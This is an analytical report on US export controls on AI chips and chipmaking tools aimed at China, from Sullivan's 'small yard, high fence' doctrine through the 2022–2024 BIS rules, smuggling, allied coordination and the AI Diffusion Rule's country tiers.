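# The Biden administration's allied chip coalition and its "small yard, high fence" doctrine

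## What did "small yard, high fence" mean?

Jake Sullivan, US national security advisor from 2021 to 2025, used the phrase "small yard, high fence" to describe the Biden administration's policy on technology trade with China. Washington would control a narrow set of technologies (the small yard) very strictly (the high fence) and leave other trade open. The controls centred on advanced computer chips, especially those that run artificial intelligence, and the machines that make them. Chivvis and Hsia (2026), in *Implementing the Biden Administration's China Strategy*, drew on interviews with thirty-three former officials and found that the administration treated technology as central to its China strategy. Its stated aim was to coexist with China on favourable terms, without expecting to defeat it.

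### Chips and the rules on selling them

Training a large AI model means repeating simple arithmetic an enormous number of times. Specialised chips do thousands of these operations at once, and developers wire tens of thousands of such chips together. Older chips can do the same arithmetic, but they need more time and electricity, so training each model costs more in a country that has only older chips.

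No country makes the best chips alone. American firms such as Nvidia and AMD design most AI processors, and other American firms supply much of the design software and several kinds of chipmaking tools. The Dutch company ASML alone makes the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits on silicon. Japan supplies other tools and many of the chemicals and wafers. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of the leading processors, while Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea dominate advanced memory. Sullivan said in an April 2023 speech that the United States makes only about 10 percent of the world's chips. Washington therefore has leverage over other countries' factories but also depends on them.

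The doctrine's basic instrument is the export control, a rule that requires a government licence to sell or send a listed item abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes these rules and decides on licence applications. It judges some case by case and reviews others with a presumption of denial, which comes close to a ban. BIS also keeps the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that may not receive controlled items without a licence. The telecoms company Huawei has been on it since 2019.

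The foreign direct product rule extends American jurisdiction to goods made abroad with US technology, software or equipment. A Taiwanese factory that uses American machines may need a US licence to sell a chip to a Chinese customer, even if the chip never enters the United States. Foreign Affairs' *The Illusion of Controls* (2023) describes how this rule fed a popular belief that Washington could use its position in the supply chain as a weapon, but is sceptical of that belief.

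### The doctrine in Sullivan's speeches

Sullivan explained the reasoning before he attached the phrase to it, in a speech on 16 September 2022 at a summit of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington research group. He said American policy had followed a "sliding scale", under which the country needed to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its competitors, and that this was no longer enough. For foundational technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips (which process and store data, respectively), he said "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible", according to the text on the White House site.

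In the same speech, Sullivan named three families of technology that would matter most over the coming decade: computing, including chips, quantum systems and AI; biotechnology and biomanufacturing; and clean energy. He suggested that 20 percent of the technologies might determine 80 percent of American success. The three families guided public investment as well as protection, so they were not simply a list of what belonged in the yard. Sullivan called for the largest lead in technologies "such as" chips, which left room for others.

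He pointed to Russia as proof that controls could do more than prevent a sale. The United States and its allies had imposed what he called the most stringent technology restrictions ever placed on a major economy, and Russia was now using chips from dishwashers in military equipment. He argued that controls could be "a new strategic asset" that harmed adversaries and weakened them on the battlefield.

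The comparison is weaker than he made it sound. Many governments had acted together against Russia because it had just invaded a neighbour. William Reinsch, a trade specialist at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, responded within days in *Schrödinger’s Cat Emerges from the Bag* that China called for a longer and more carefully built strategy, which allies might not accept. Russia also kept obtaining some chips despite the sanctions, as the former Pentagon and Treasury official Josh Gotbaum noted in a 2023 Brookings collection of responses.

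BIS issued its main controls on chips and chipmaking tools on 7 October 2022. Five days later, at the launch of the National Security Strategy, Sullivan gave the policy its name. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, Sullivan (2022) acknowledged that think tanks and universities had cited "small yard, high fence" for years, and added, "We are now implementing it." His test for what belonged inside the yard was "chokepoints for foundational technologies". A chokepoint is a product or production stage that a few suppliers control, which makes restrictions on it hard to work around.

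The metaphor was at least twelve years old by then. In April 2010 Robert Gates, Barack Obama's defence secretary, proposed overhauling export controls to put "higher walls" around "fewer, more critical items", as quoted in Space Foundation's *Gates Announces Export Reform* (2010). A White House fact sheet from the same day, quoted by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2010), described the aim as building "high walls around a smaller yard". Gates cited Frederick the Great's maxim that whoever defends everything defends nothing, according to Arms Control Today's *Gates Outlines Export Control Overhaul*. In late 2018 Lorand Laskai and Samm Sacks credited Gates with the phrase "small yard, high fence". Their essay, reprinted by Al Majalla as *The Right Way to Protect America's Innovation Advantage*, argued against the first Trump administration's drift toward separating the American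 and Chinese technology sectors.

Gates wanted a smaller yard to loosen a system that, according to the fact sheet, tried to protect too much, whereas Sullivan used the same image to describe a large tightening of controls. Reinsch had read the September speech as abandoning the old policy of "higher fences around a smaller number of items". Twenty-six days after that speech, Sullivan presented the new controls as an application of that policy.

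Sullivan defended the approach to a wider audience at Brookings on 27 April 2023. He said the measures were "tailored", covered "a narrow slice of technology", and did not amount to the "technology blockade" that Beijing alleged. He described the aim as "de-risking", or cutting dangerous dependencies, rather than decoupling, or separating the US and Chinese economies, and pointed out that trade between the two countries had set a record the year before.

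In October 2024, back at Brookings, he explained how officials chose what to control. The White House transcript lists "at least four questions":

- Which sensitive technologies are, or will probably become, foundational to national security?
- Where does the United States have a distinct advantage that competitors will try hardest to close, and where is it behind and open to coercion?
- Do competitors have immediate substitutes, from home or from third countries, that would undercut a control?
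- How broad and deep a coalition could Washington build and sustain around it?

The yard was small, he said, and "we're not looking to expand it needlessly."

### Where does the yard end?

This metaphor is hard to reconcile with the September 2022 goal of the largest possible lead. The yard limits which items the government controls, but the goal gives it a reason to keep adding items, because almost any further restriction that slows a competitor makes the lead a little longer. Under the sliding scale, older products could be sold once the frontier had moved far enough ahead of them. A control fixed at a given level of performance instead covers more of the market every year as ordinary chips improve past that level, so the yard can grow without anyone rewriting the rule.

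The chokepoint test also expands the yard. If China cannot buy a chip, the American lead depends on whether China can make one, so chipmaking tools need controls too. If China cannot buy the tools, their components become the next candidates for control. BIS restricted exports of both chips and tools to China in October 2022 and widened the rules in 2023 and 2024.

The word "foundational" does little to stop this. Older export controls mostly covered items that an inspector could link to a weapon. In ChinaTalk's *New Chip Export Controls Explained*, a speaker contrasts such items with the "force multipliers" Sullivan had in mind, which matter because they improve so much else in the economy and the armed forces. The same processor can help to design a missile or translate a web page. Sullivan himself said computing was important because of its role in discoveries across nearly every science,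 in economic growth and in military modernisation. Computing is valuable to the military because it has so many uses, so there is no clean way to restrict only the military ones.

Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics wrote in the Brookings collection that the 2022 controls affected chips for data centres, autonomous vehicles and many ordinary uses of AI. Gotbaum called the result "obviously a much bigger backyard" in the same collection. *The Illusion of Controls* went further, concluding that the new policy had in effect erased the line between civilian and military uses in advanced chips and supercomputing.

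Sullivan and his critics could both describe the same rules accurately and still disagree, partly because neither settled on one measure of "small." The yard of 2022 was small in product lines and in the value of trade, and Sullivan's record trade figure is fair evidence of that, but it was enormous when measured by how much of the future economy might run on the controlled items.

The four questions of 2024 narrow the scope of controls somewhat, since asking about substitutes and coalitions should screen out controls that would fail. But they test only whether a control will work, so a government could satisfy them and still restrict a great deal. None of the four covers the harm a control would do to American companies or civilian users. Chorzempa had warned a year and a half earlier that firms that lose Chinese revenue, or that foreign customers "design out" of their products for fear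 of future rules, may fall behind the frontier, leaving Washington with less to control.

### The objections and Sullivan's answers

Oren Cass of American Compass, a conservative economic policy group, thought the doctrine too weak because it focused on military risk, while he objected to the trading relationship as a whole. In the Brookings responses, he argued that China would remain corrosive even if it disarmed, because competition with state-subsidised companies lets Chinese officials shape American investment and jobs, and because firms chasing Chinese profits defer to the Communist Party. He thought only decoupling, not de-risking, would solve this. Sullivan replied in 2024 that returning to the almost non-existent trade of the Cold War would be a mistake, and he favoured tariffs on strategic sectors to address the economic harms Cass described.

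Beijing, by contrast, sees the policy as containment under a security label. In October 2022, a foreign ministry spokesperson accused Washington of abusing export controls to "wantonly hobble Chinese enterprises" (Ambrose, *New Semiconductor Export Controls Coming Into Focus*, 2022). Another spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, made much the same complaint after the Commerce Department announced new limits on remote access to advanced chips in November 2026, accusing Washington of repeatedly stretching the definition of national security (*China-US tech tensions flare ahead of Trump-Xi talks*, 2026).

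Sullivan's denial of a blockade holds for trade in general but is less persuasive for chips, where the government had openly set out to keep China as far behind as it could. Sheehan (2022), in *Biden's Unprecedented Semiconductor Bet*, described rules that aimed to "fatally undermine" China's ability to manufacture semiconductors. In the Brookings responses, former Wall Street Journal reporter Bob Davis agreed with Sullivan that Beijing exaggerated, but he found the breadth of the effort "astonishing" and well beyond what the first Trump administration had tried. A policy can be motivated by security and still contain China, and Sullivan's speeches establish only the motive.

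Other analysts doubted that the United States could do this by itself. The administration had reportedly pressed other governments for matching controls and, Ambrose wrote, went ahead in October 2022 without public commitments from them. *The Illusion of Controls* argued that semiconductors show how hard it is for any country to weaponise a shared supply chain. Before the October rules appeared, ChinaFile's *New Export Controls on Chinese Semiconductors May Prove Self-Defeating* (2022) warned that restrictions on older chipmaking equipment would hurt American firms and do little to stop Chinese innovation. It recommended pushing the frontier forward instead. By April 2023, Sullivan could answer that "key allies and partners have followed suit", since Japan and the Netherlands had agreed to restrict exports of their own tools. The coalition question of 2024 then made allied support part of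 the method.

By the end of the administration, a broader criticism had taken hold. Henry Farrell, a political scientist, had allowed in 2023 that the approach might counter China at modest economic cost if the yard stayed small. In December 2024, Geoffrey Gertz of the Center for a New American Security argued in *Goodbye to Small Yard, High Fence*, published in The New York Times, that the policy had two inherently conflicting goals, to fundamentally shift the geopolitics of technology and to leave the global economic order undisturbed. Gertz thought it was falling short of both and expected Donald Trump's team to keep the tools and drop the restraint. That forecast was only partly right. Two years later, Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* found that the US faced a choice between making deals with China and enforcing controls firmly. Deal-making fits Sullivan's doctrine badly, because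 controls that Washington will relax as part of a deal look much more like the economic weapon Beijing describes.

In *The Tech High Ground*, an essay in the May/June issue of Foreign Affairs, Sullivan (2026) still calls "small yard, high fence" "the best approach" to protecting sensitive technology. He warns that relaxing controls on advanced computing would surrender one of the most decisive advantages the United States and its allies hold. Critics say the controls backfired by driving China to build its own chip industry. Sullivan replies that Chinese leaders had made this a top priority, and spent heavily on it, before anyone contemplated the controls. His reply is good on Beijing's intentions but weaker on Chinese companies, which had less reason to buy domestic chips while they could still buy better foreign ones.

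The essay also makes the fence a smaller part of the overall strategy. Sullivan now argues that China has been competing for production, scale and control of critical inputs such as processed rare earths and batteries, while Americans concentrated on being first to invent. He therefore wants public investment and allied manufacturing alongside protection, plus faster military innovation, wider use of American digital systems abroad and enough cooperation with Beijing to avoid catastrophe. His position is close to that of Wessner (2026), who finds in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* that controls can delay China but cannot secure lasting American leadership. Sullivan leaves the yard's boundary as open-ended as before, with further examples of the approach that include controls on biotechnology equipment and limits on American investment in Chinese quantum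 computing.

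## How did the controls on China work, and what did they achieve?

BIS issued the controls in three rounds, in October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024. It wrote the later rounds partly to close gaps that companies had found in the earlier ones.

### October 2022: chips, factories and people

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) required a licence to export a chip to China if the chip both scored at least 4,800 on the measure BIS later named total processing performance (TPP) and exchanged data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. TPP is a chip's operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of each operation, so a chip reaches 4,800 with 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second or 300 trillion 16-bit ones. Interconnect speed matters because slow links leave the chips in a training run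 idle while they wait for data from one another.

The limits on factories worked differently. A seller needed a licence for any item under US jurisdiction, however ordinary, if the seller knew it would help to make chips at an advanced Chinese plant. BIS defined three kinds of advanced plant:

- those making logic chips at the 16/14-nanometre generation or newer, or with non-planar (three-dimensional) transistors;
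- those making NAND flash memory, the kind used for storage, with 128 layers or more;
- those making DRAM, a computer's working memory, at 18 nanometres or less.

BIS presumed denial for Chinese-owned plants and judged applications for American and most allied-owned ones case by case.

The ban on support by "US persons" also required American citizens, residents and companies to get a licence before shipping equipment to those plants, arranging shipments or servicing equipment there, even if the equipment contained nothing American. BIS argued that China's policy of merging civilian and military industry made it too hard to tell which chips would end up in weapons. The Wall Street Journal reported within days that American toolmakers were pulling staff out of Yangtze Memory, China's leading flash manufacturer.

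### October 2023: the thresholds change

The 2022 rule restricted only chips that met thresholds for both computing power and link speed, so Nvidia responded by slowing the links. The A800 and H800 kept the AI computing power of the original A100 and H100 but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second, down from 600 on the A100 and 900 on the H100. This let Nvidia sell them freely to ordinary Chinese customers.

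A year later BIS conceded that such chips offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability". Its new rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), dropped the interconnect test, a change that National Law Review also singled out. The rule relied on TPP and performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's silicon in square millimetres. For data-centre chips it set two levels of control:

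- A chip needed a licence, with a presumption of denial for China, if its TPP was at least 4,800, or if its TPP was at least 1,600 and its density at least 5.92.
- A less powerful chip needed only advance notice to BIS, which had 25 days to object. This level covered a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 with a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, and a TPP of at least 1,600 with a density from 3.2 up to 5.92.

BIS added a density threshold to stop buyers from replacing one large chip with several small ones. A chip with a TPP of 2,000 on 300 square millimetres of silicon would pass a test based on TPP alone, but its density of 6.7 would put it under the stricter control. To stay below both thresholds, a manufacturer has to spread modest computing power over a large area of expensive silicon.

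Nvidia did that with the H20. The chip performs 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 296 × 8 = 2,368, which is 32 below the 2,400 line. Its silicon measures about 814 square millimetres, which gives a density of about 2.9. The H20's TPP exceeds 1,600, but the tests that start at that level also require a density of at least 3.2. If the chip had performed 300 trillion operations per second, Nvidia would have had to notify BIS before shipping it.

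The table applies both rules to figures from Nvidia's published specifications, for an ordinary commercial customer in China.

| Chip | TPP | Link speed (GB/s) | Performance density | 2022 rule | 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | Licence | Licence |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | Free | Licence |
| H100 | 15,832 | 900 | 19.4 | Licence | Licence |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 | 19.4 | Free | Licence |
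| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | Free | Free |

The thresholds greatly reduced the computing power of the chips Chinese buyers could get. The H20 has only about 15 percent of the H100's. But because the formula was published, engineers could see what it left out. The rules no longer tested interconnect speed, so Nvidia gave the H20 full-speed links. It also gave the chip 96 gigabytes of memory that moves data at 4 terabytes per second, faster than the H100's. Inference, or running a finished model, often depends more on memory speed than on arithmetic, so the H20 was much better at it than its TPP suggests.

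The 2023 rule also extended the licence requirement beyond China to countries that Washington lists for national security, missile-technology or arms-embargo reasons, with exceptions for some close partners. BIS did this because it had seen reports of Chinese companies buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centres abroad. For most of the added countries, BIS presumed approval unless the buyer or its parent company was headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country. The rules largely did not cover renting computing power remotely until the remote-access measure of November 2026.

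### December 2024: memory and more tools

The third round directly addressed high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which stacks memory chips beside the processor and feeds it data fast enough to keep it busy. BIS controlled HBM that moves more than 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre, according to WorldECR (2024). The limit applied to memory sold separately, so Nvidia could still ship HBM to China inside an H20.

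The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China’s Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024) lists new controls on 24 types of chipmaking tools and three types of software, including software that lets older machines make advanced chips. The bureau also added 140 names to the Entity List, among them chip factories, toolmakers and investment firms. New foreign direct product rules covered tools made abroad, even those containing a single American chip, but exempted several allied countries.

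The announcement describes these controls as "small yard, high fence", but one of its two stated objectives was "impairing the PRC's development of an indigenous semiconductor ecosystem". That goal covers an entire industry, so it fits Sullivan's aim of the largest possible lead better than it fits a small yard.

### What happened to Chinese chipmaking?

BIS later explained that it put much of the 2022 rule into force at once because a six-month delay would have given Chinese factories time to stockpile tools. The factories stockpiled anyway, since many tools remained legal and allied governments took until mid-2023 to restrict their own. According to SEMI, the industry's trade association, toolmakers' billings in China rose from about $28 billion in 2022 to almost $50 billion in 2024, while billings in the rest of the world fell from about $79 billion to $68 billion. The Chinese total includes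 sales to foreign-owned plants and sales of equipment for ordinary chips, so only part of the increase was stockpiling of sensitive tools.

Output of AI chips is harder to establish. Jeffrey Kessler, the official who oversees BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Three months later, Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading model, the 910C, in 2026. Neither figure is a count of finished chips, and Kessler had an interest in showing that the controls worked.

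Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies reported in March 2025 that TSMC had made more than two million pieces of processor silicon that reached Huawei through intermediaries, in breach of the controls. Huawei's shipments in those years therefore overstate what Chinese factories could produce. The research firm SemiAnalysis argued in September 2025 that HBM had become the tighter limit on Huawei's production, which suggests that the control on memory hit a real weakness.

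The Biden administration's rules of 2022 to 2024 probably made China's chip expansion slower and more expensive by cutting off parts, American engineers and memory. They did not create China's most serious equipment gap or, as Sullivan points out, its drive to make its own chips. TechInsights, a firm that takes chips apart to see how they were made, identified a 7-nanometre chip from SMIC, China's largest contract manufacturer, in July 2022, three months before the first round of rules. The main barrier to making more advanced chips also predated the rules, because the Dutch government had kept ASML from shipping its most advanced lithography machines to China since 2019.

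The controls did change what Chinese companies buy. In August 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) described domestic chips as having cornered the Chinese market. Market share is weak evidence of quality when two governments are keeping out the main competitor. Three months later, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (AsiaOne, 2026), a Reuters report, found that Nvidia's H200, a chip from the H100's generation, still had capabilities that Chinese alternatives had yet to match.

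### How many chips got through?

Even the most careful estimate of smuggling is very uncertain. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, writing for the Center for a New American Security in 2025, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with 140,000 as their central figure. That is not far below Kessler's upper estimate of Huawei's output in 2025, and the smuggled chips were generally better. The Financial Times, drawing on sales contracts and company filings, reported that at least $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China in three months of 2025.

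Individual cases suggest how the trade can reach that size. According to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*, a Chinese national faces charges over 917 smuggled servers. If each server held eight chips, a common arrangement, the case would involve more than 7,300 chips.

The best-known investigation concerns Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore. The New York Times reported in 2025 that Megaspeed had bought about $2 billion of Nvidia's products. The Commerce Department began examining the company in 2024, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Justice Department Leads Criminal Probe Into Megaspeed Chip Sales* (2026), and Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026). The US government did not publicly confirm a criminal investigation, led by the Justice Department,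 until November 2026. The Express Tribune's *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports* (2026) describes divisions within the Trump administration over the affair. An investigation is not proof that Megaspeed broke the law, but the dates show how slowly enforcement moves when chips can lose much of their value in two years.

Another weak point is that BIS depends heavily on sellers to know their customers. *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* (Dent, 2026) said in October that US officials had reportedly found gaps in Nvidia's checks.

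### Did the controls hold back Chinese AI?

Chinese developers have repeatedly said that they lack computing power. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that the embargo on advanced chips was the problem for his company and that money never had been. In its December 2025 paper on the V3.2 model, DeepSeek attributed the model's narrower knowledge of the world to its using less training computation than the leading closed models. Justin Lin, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said in January 2026 that serving existing customers consumed most of his team's computing power, while American labs could devote far more to research. Developers may have reasons to exaggerate a shortage, such as excusing a weak result or attracting state support, but both companies described one that limited their development of models.

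DeepSeek also shows how much the gaps in the rules mattered. It trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s, the chips Nvidia had designed to get around the 2022 interconnect test. For much of the Biden period, Chinese companies could buy such weakened American chips in large numbers. Nvidia's revenue from China rose under the controls, from $5.8 billion in the financial year that ended in January 2023 to $17.1 billion two years later. Those totals include gaming and other products, but they suggest that the controls fell well short of a blockade.

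Epoch AI, a research group, measures the resulting gap between American and Chinese models by combining scores from many benchmarks into one index and checking how long China's best model takes to match each American advance. In January 2026 it found that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with individual gaps of four to fourteen months.

That figure does not isolate the effect of the controls. Chinese labs were already behind in October 2022, American companies had far more money to spend, and Chinese developers can learn from published American research and from the outputs of American models. Comparing each country's best model also leaves out how many people its companies can serve. There is fairly strong evidence that the controls reduced the amount of computing power in China, but only weak evidence that they widened the gap between the best models.

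Prices also suggest that China had too few chips. By the end of October 2026, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier, according to a source in the Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. But by then demand for AI had surged and Beijing was also limiting imports, so American policy explains only part of the increase.

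### The cost in minerals

China retaliated by restricting exports of materials whose supply it dominates. In July 2023 it announced that it would require licences to export gallium and germanium, which are used in specialised chips, fibre optics and infrared equipment, and it later added graphite and antimony. On 3 December 2024, one day after the third round of American controls, it banned sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. The US Geological Survey had estimated a month earlier that a complete ban on gallium and germanium could cut American output by $3.4 billion, a small loss for the whole economy but a serious one for a defence supplier with no other source.

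The larger setback came in 2025. In September BIS extended Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed firms. Beijing responded in October with rare-earth controls that covered goods made in other countries, much as the American foreign direct product rule does. Within weeks the two governments agreed to suspend both measures for a year, and Beijing also suspended its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony. China had shown that it could get an American export control suspended. The chip controls were only partly to blame, since China had introduced rare-earth licensing in April 2025 in response to Donald Trump's tariffs.

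### Selling the chips again

The Trump administration ended the H20's exemption in April 2025 by telling Nvidia that the chip would need a licence despite its scores. Nvidia took a charge of about $4.5 billion for stock and orders it could no longer use. In July the administration reversed itself, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15 percent of its H20 revenue from China. Chinese regulators then questioned the chip's security and discouraged companies from buying it.

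After a summit with Xi Jinping that autumn, Trump went further and said he would allow sales of the H200. Its TPP is 15,832, the same as the H100's, which is more than three times the 2023 limit and almost seven times the H20's TPP. In January 2026 the United States replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review and imposed a 25 percent tariff on the chips as they passed through the United States on their way to China. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said Kessler pressed his staff to approve sales faster.

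Washington approved ten Chinese buyers for Nvidia's H200 chips, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but in July 2026 Kessler told Congress that "very few" had shipped to China or Hong Kong, as Quaggin (2026) reported in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*. The obstacle was now Beijing, which wanted companies to use Chinese processors for inference and gave only limited permission to import H200s for training. ByteDance and Tencent received their first deliveries in August. According to James, the American licences reportedly allowed each company up to 100,000 chips but required most of them to stay outside the mainland.

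By early November several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 H200s each, and about 600,000 more were in Hong Kong awaiting Chinese approval, according to people who spoke to Reuters. On 17 November Colette Kress of Nvidia told investors that the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from this generation to China in the quarter to 25 October, and that it was no longer shipping them. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) notes that she gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent.

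The two reports are difficult to reconcile. At roughly $25,000 to $30,000 a chip, $2.4 billion would pay for fewer than 100,000 H200s, so either most of the Hong Kong stock does not appear in that quarter's sales or the 600,000 figure is too high. At the start of December 2026, the United States permitted H200 sales to China, but Nvidia's shipments had stopped. Chinese buyers have turned to a weaker chip that Nvidia can sell under the export rules. Reuters reported in October that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than three million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, with a combined list price above $35 billion.

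## How were allies recruited, and how were countries ranked?

Washington recruited the Netherlands and Japan by restricting American companies first and then asking both governments to follow. In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration ranked every country by how freely its companies could buy AI chips. The Trump administration dropped that ranking, but Washington and its allies still disagree over chipmaking tools.

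### The gamble of October 2022

The first controls immediately restricted American toolmakers but left their Dutch and Japanese competitors largely free to sell to China. CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal* calls this "a major diplomatic gamble". China would probably have needed decades to replace the American tools by itself, but it might have needed only a year or two with Dutch or Japanese help.

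Dutch and Japanese firms had seen less and less reason to compete directly in the types of equipment that American companies dominated, because rival machines could cost billions to develop and might win little of the market. A large Chinese market without American sellers could have made the investment worthwhile. Dutch and Japanese firms might then have taken customers from American companies elsewhere too, costing the United States revenue with little effect on China.

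According to CSIS, Washington took the risk partly to get ahead of Chinese stockpiling and partly to show allies that it was willing to bear any costs it asked them to bear.

In late January 2023 the Dutch and Japanese governments agreed to join. Some officials told CSIS that "understanding" was a better word than "deal", since details remained open. Neither the two governments nor the United States published anything, probably to avoid provoking Chinese retaliation. CSIS's sources confirmed that the Netherlands and Japan would stop their companies from selling substitutes for the banned American tools and would restrict exports of their own advanced lithography machines.

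The Dutch government then needed a legal basis. The Wassenaar Arrangement, the main international agreement on sensitive exports, already covered ASML's most advanced machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light. It did not cover the next most advanced, immersion machines, which shine deep ultraviolet (DUV) light through a layer of water. Adding them required the consent of every member, including Russia. The government used part of an EU regulation that lets a member state control unlisted goods on grounds of public security without a vote by the others. CSIS had expected it to use the same regulation's provision on weapons of mass destruction.

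Japan's rule took effect on 23 July 2023. It covered 23 types of equipment and did not name China. The Dutch rule followed on 1 September and required a licence for ASML's NXT:2000i and newer immersion machines.

### Where the allied rules stopped

Both allies restricted exports of specific listed machines, while the American rules also covered ordinary tools for advanced Chinese plants. A Japanese company could still sell such a plant any machine that was not on Japan's list.

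The United States barred its citizens from supporting advanced chipmaking in China, but the Netherlands and Japan did not adopt a similar ban, so their engineers could keep maintaining machines already there. This mattered because lithography machines need regular servicing and spare parts to stay accurate.

The Dutch rule also left out the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, older immersion machines that can make 7-nanometre chips by printing a layer in several passes. In October 2023 BIS claimed authority over sales of these machines to advanced Chinese plants if they had any American content. The Netherlands introduced a licence requirement for them in September 2024, which returned decisions about the Dutch company's sales to the Dutch government.

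By then ASML had sold a lot of equipment to China, whose share of the company's revenue from new machines rose from 14 percent in 2022 to 29 percent in 2023 and 41 percent in 2024. Many of those machines were for ordinary chips, but the figures suggest that CSIS was too quick to say in early 2023 that the gamble had succeeded.

South Korea and Taiwan needed different terms because Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC own large chip plants in China. The Commerce Department first gave such companies one-year authorisations to keep buying American tools. Alan Estevez, who then oversaw BIS, said in February 2023 that Washington would probably cap how advanced the plants could become. Samsung and SK Hynix later received open-ended permission, but the Trump administration ended it on 31 December 2025 and moved to annual approvals.

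### Who escaped the December 2024 rule?

The third round of controls gave Washington a stronger way to press other toolmaking countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended American jurisdiction to specified foreign-made tools containing a chip made with American equipment. BIS presumes that every chip meets this test, so the rule could reach almost any modern tool on its lists. One part covered advanced tools going to China and other arms-embargoed countries. Another covered a wider range of equipment going to certain organisations on the Entity List, mainly those involved in making advanced chips.

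BIS then exempted most sales made from listed countries, whose governments belonged to multilateral export-control groups and had the legal power to control the important tools. A country not on the list could also earn an exemption from the part covering advanced tools by adopting equivalent controls. Japan and the Netherlands were exempt, but equipment from Israel, Malaysia, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan was not, according to Project Blue's *US tightens regulations for 140 semiconductor companies*.

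A listed country therefore needed only the power to match the American controls, even if it had not yet done so, which makes the exemption less of a reward for cooperation than it first appears. South Korea's absence from the list is also hard to explain by membership alone, since it belongs to the Wassenaar Arrangement. BIS did treat South Korea more leniently than Taiwan. To supply the listed Chinese organisations, a seller in South Korea needed an American licence for only one category of equipment, and only if Seoul had no equivalent control. A seller in Taiwan needed one for a much longer list.

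### How the AI Diffusion Rule ranked countries

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, required a licence to send advanced AI chips anywhere in the world. It used the stricter of the two 2023 thresholds, so the list of restricted chips barely changed. Its exceptions divided countries into three groups, which became known as tiers.

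The top tier had 18 partners: Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan. Companies based in these places could buy chips without a licence after certifying that they would not pass the chips to outsiders or rent outsiders enough computing power to train a controlled model.

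The bottom tier consisted of Macau and the countries under an American arms embargo. Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *BIS Further Targets China's Ability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024) lists 23 of these, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. BIS continued to presume denial of license applications for them.

Every other country fell into the middle tier, where a buyer had three ways to get chips:

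- A small order needed no licence. Each buyer could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year.
- A larger order needed a licence, which BIS would presume to approve until the country reached a cap of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027. After that, it would deny further applications.
- A trusted data-centre operator could apply for a standing authorisation, which did not count towards the country's cap.

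The country cap equals about 49,900 Nvidia H100 chips (790,000,000 ÷ 15,832). The table converts the main limits the same way.

| Limit in the middle tier | TPP | Equivalent in H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| Country cap, 2025–2027 | 790 million | 49,900 |
| Country cap, if doubled by agreement | 1.58 billion | 99,800 |
| National operator, per country, early 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
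| National operator, per country, end of 2026 | 4.27 billion | 269,900 |
| National operator, per country, 2027 | 5.06 billion | 319,900 |

A government could double its cap by giving Washington security assurances. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) described these as agreements to align export controls, clean energy and technology security with the United States. The cap was the same for India as for Iceland. Because it was set in computing power, it allowed fewer chips of each new generation. A cap of 790 million TPP (total processing performance) would allow only about 22,000 of Nvidia's B200s, the H100's successor.

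One of the two ways operators could qualify was "universal" status, which was open to companies based in the United States or a partner country and let them build almost anywhere outside the bottom tier. They could put no more than 25 percent of their AI computing power outside the United States and the top-tier countries, and no more than 7 percent in any one country outside that group. American companies also had to keep at least half in the United States. An American company with the equivalent of a million Nvidia H100 chips could therefore install the equivalent of at most 70,000 in Brazil.

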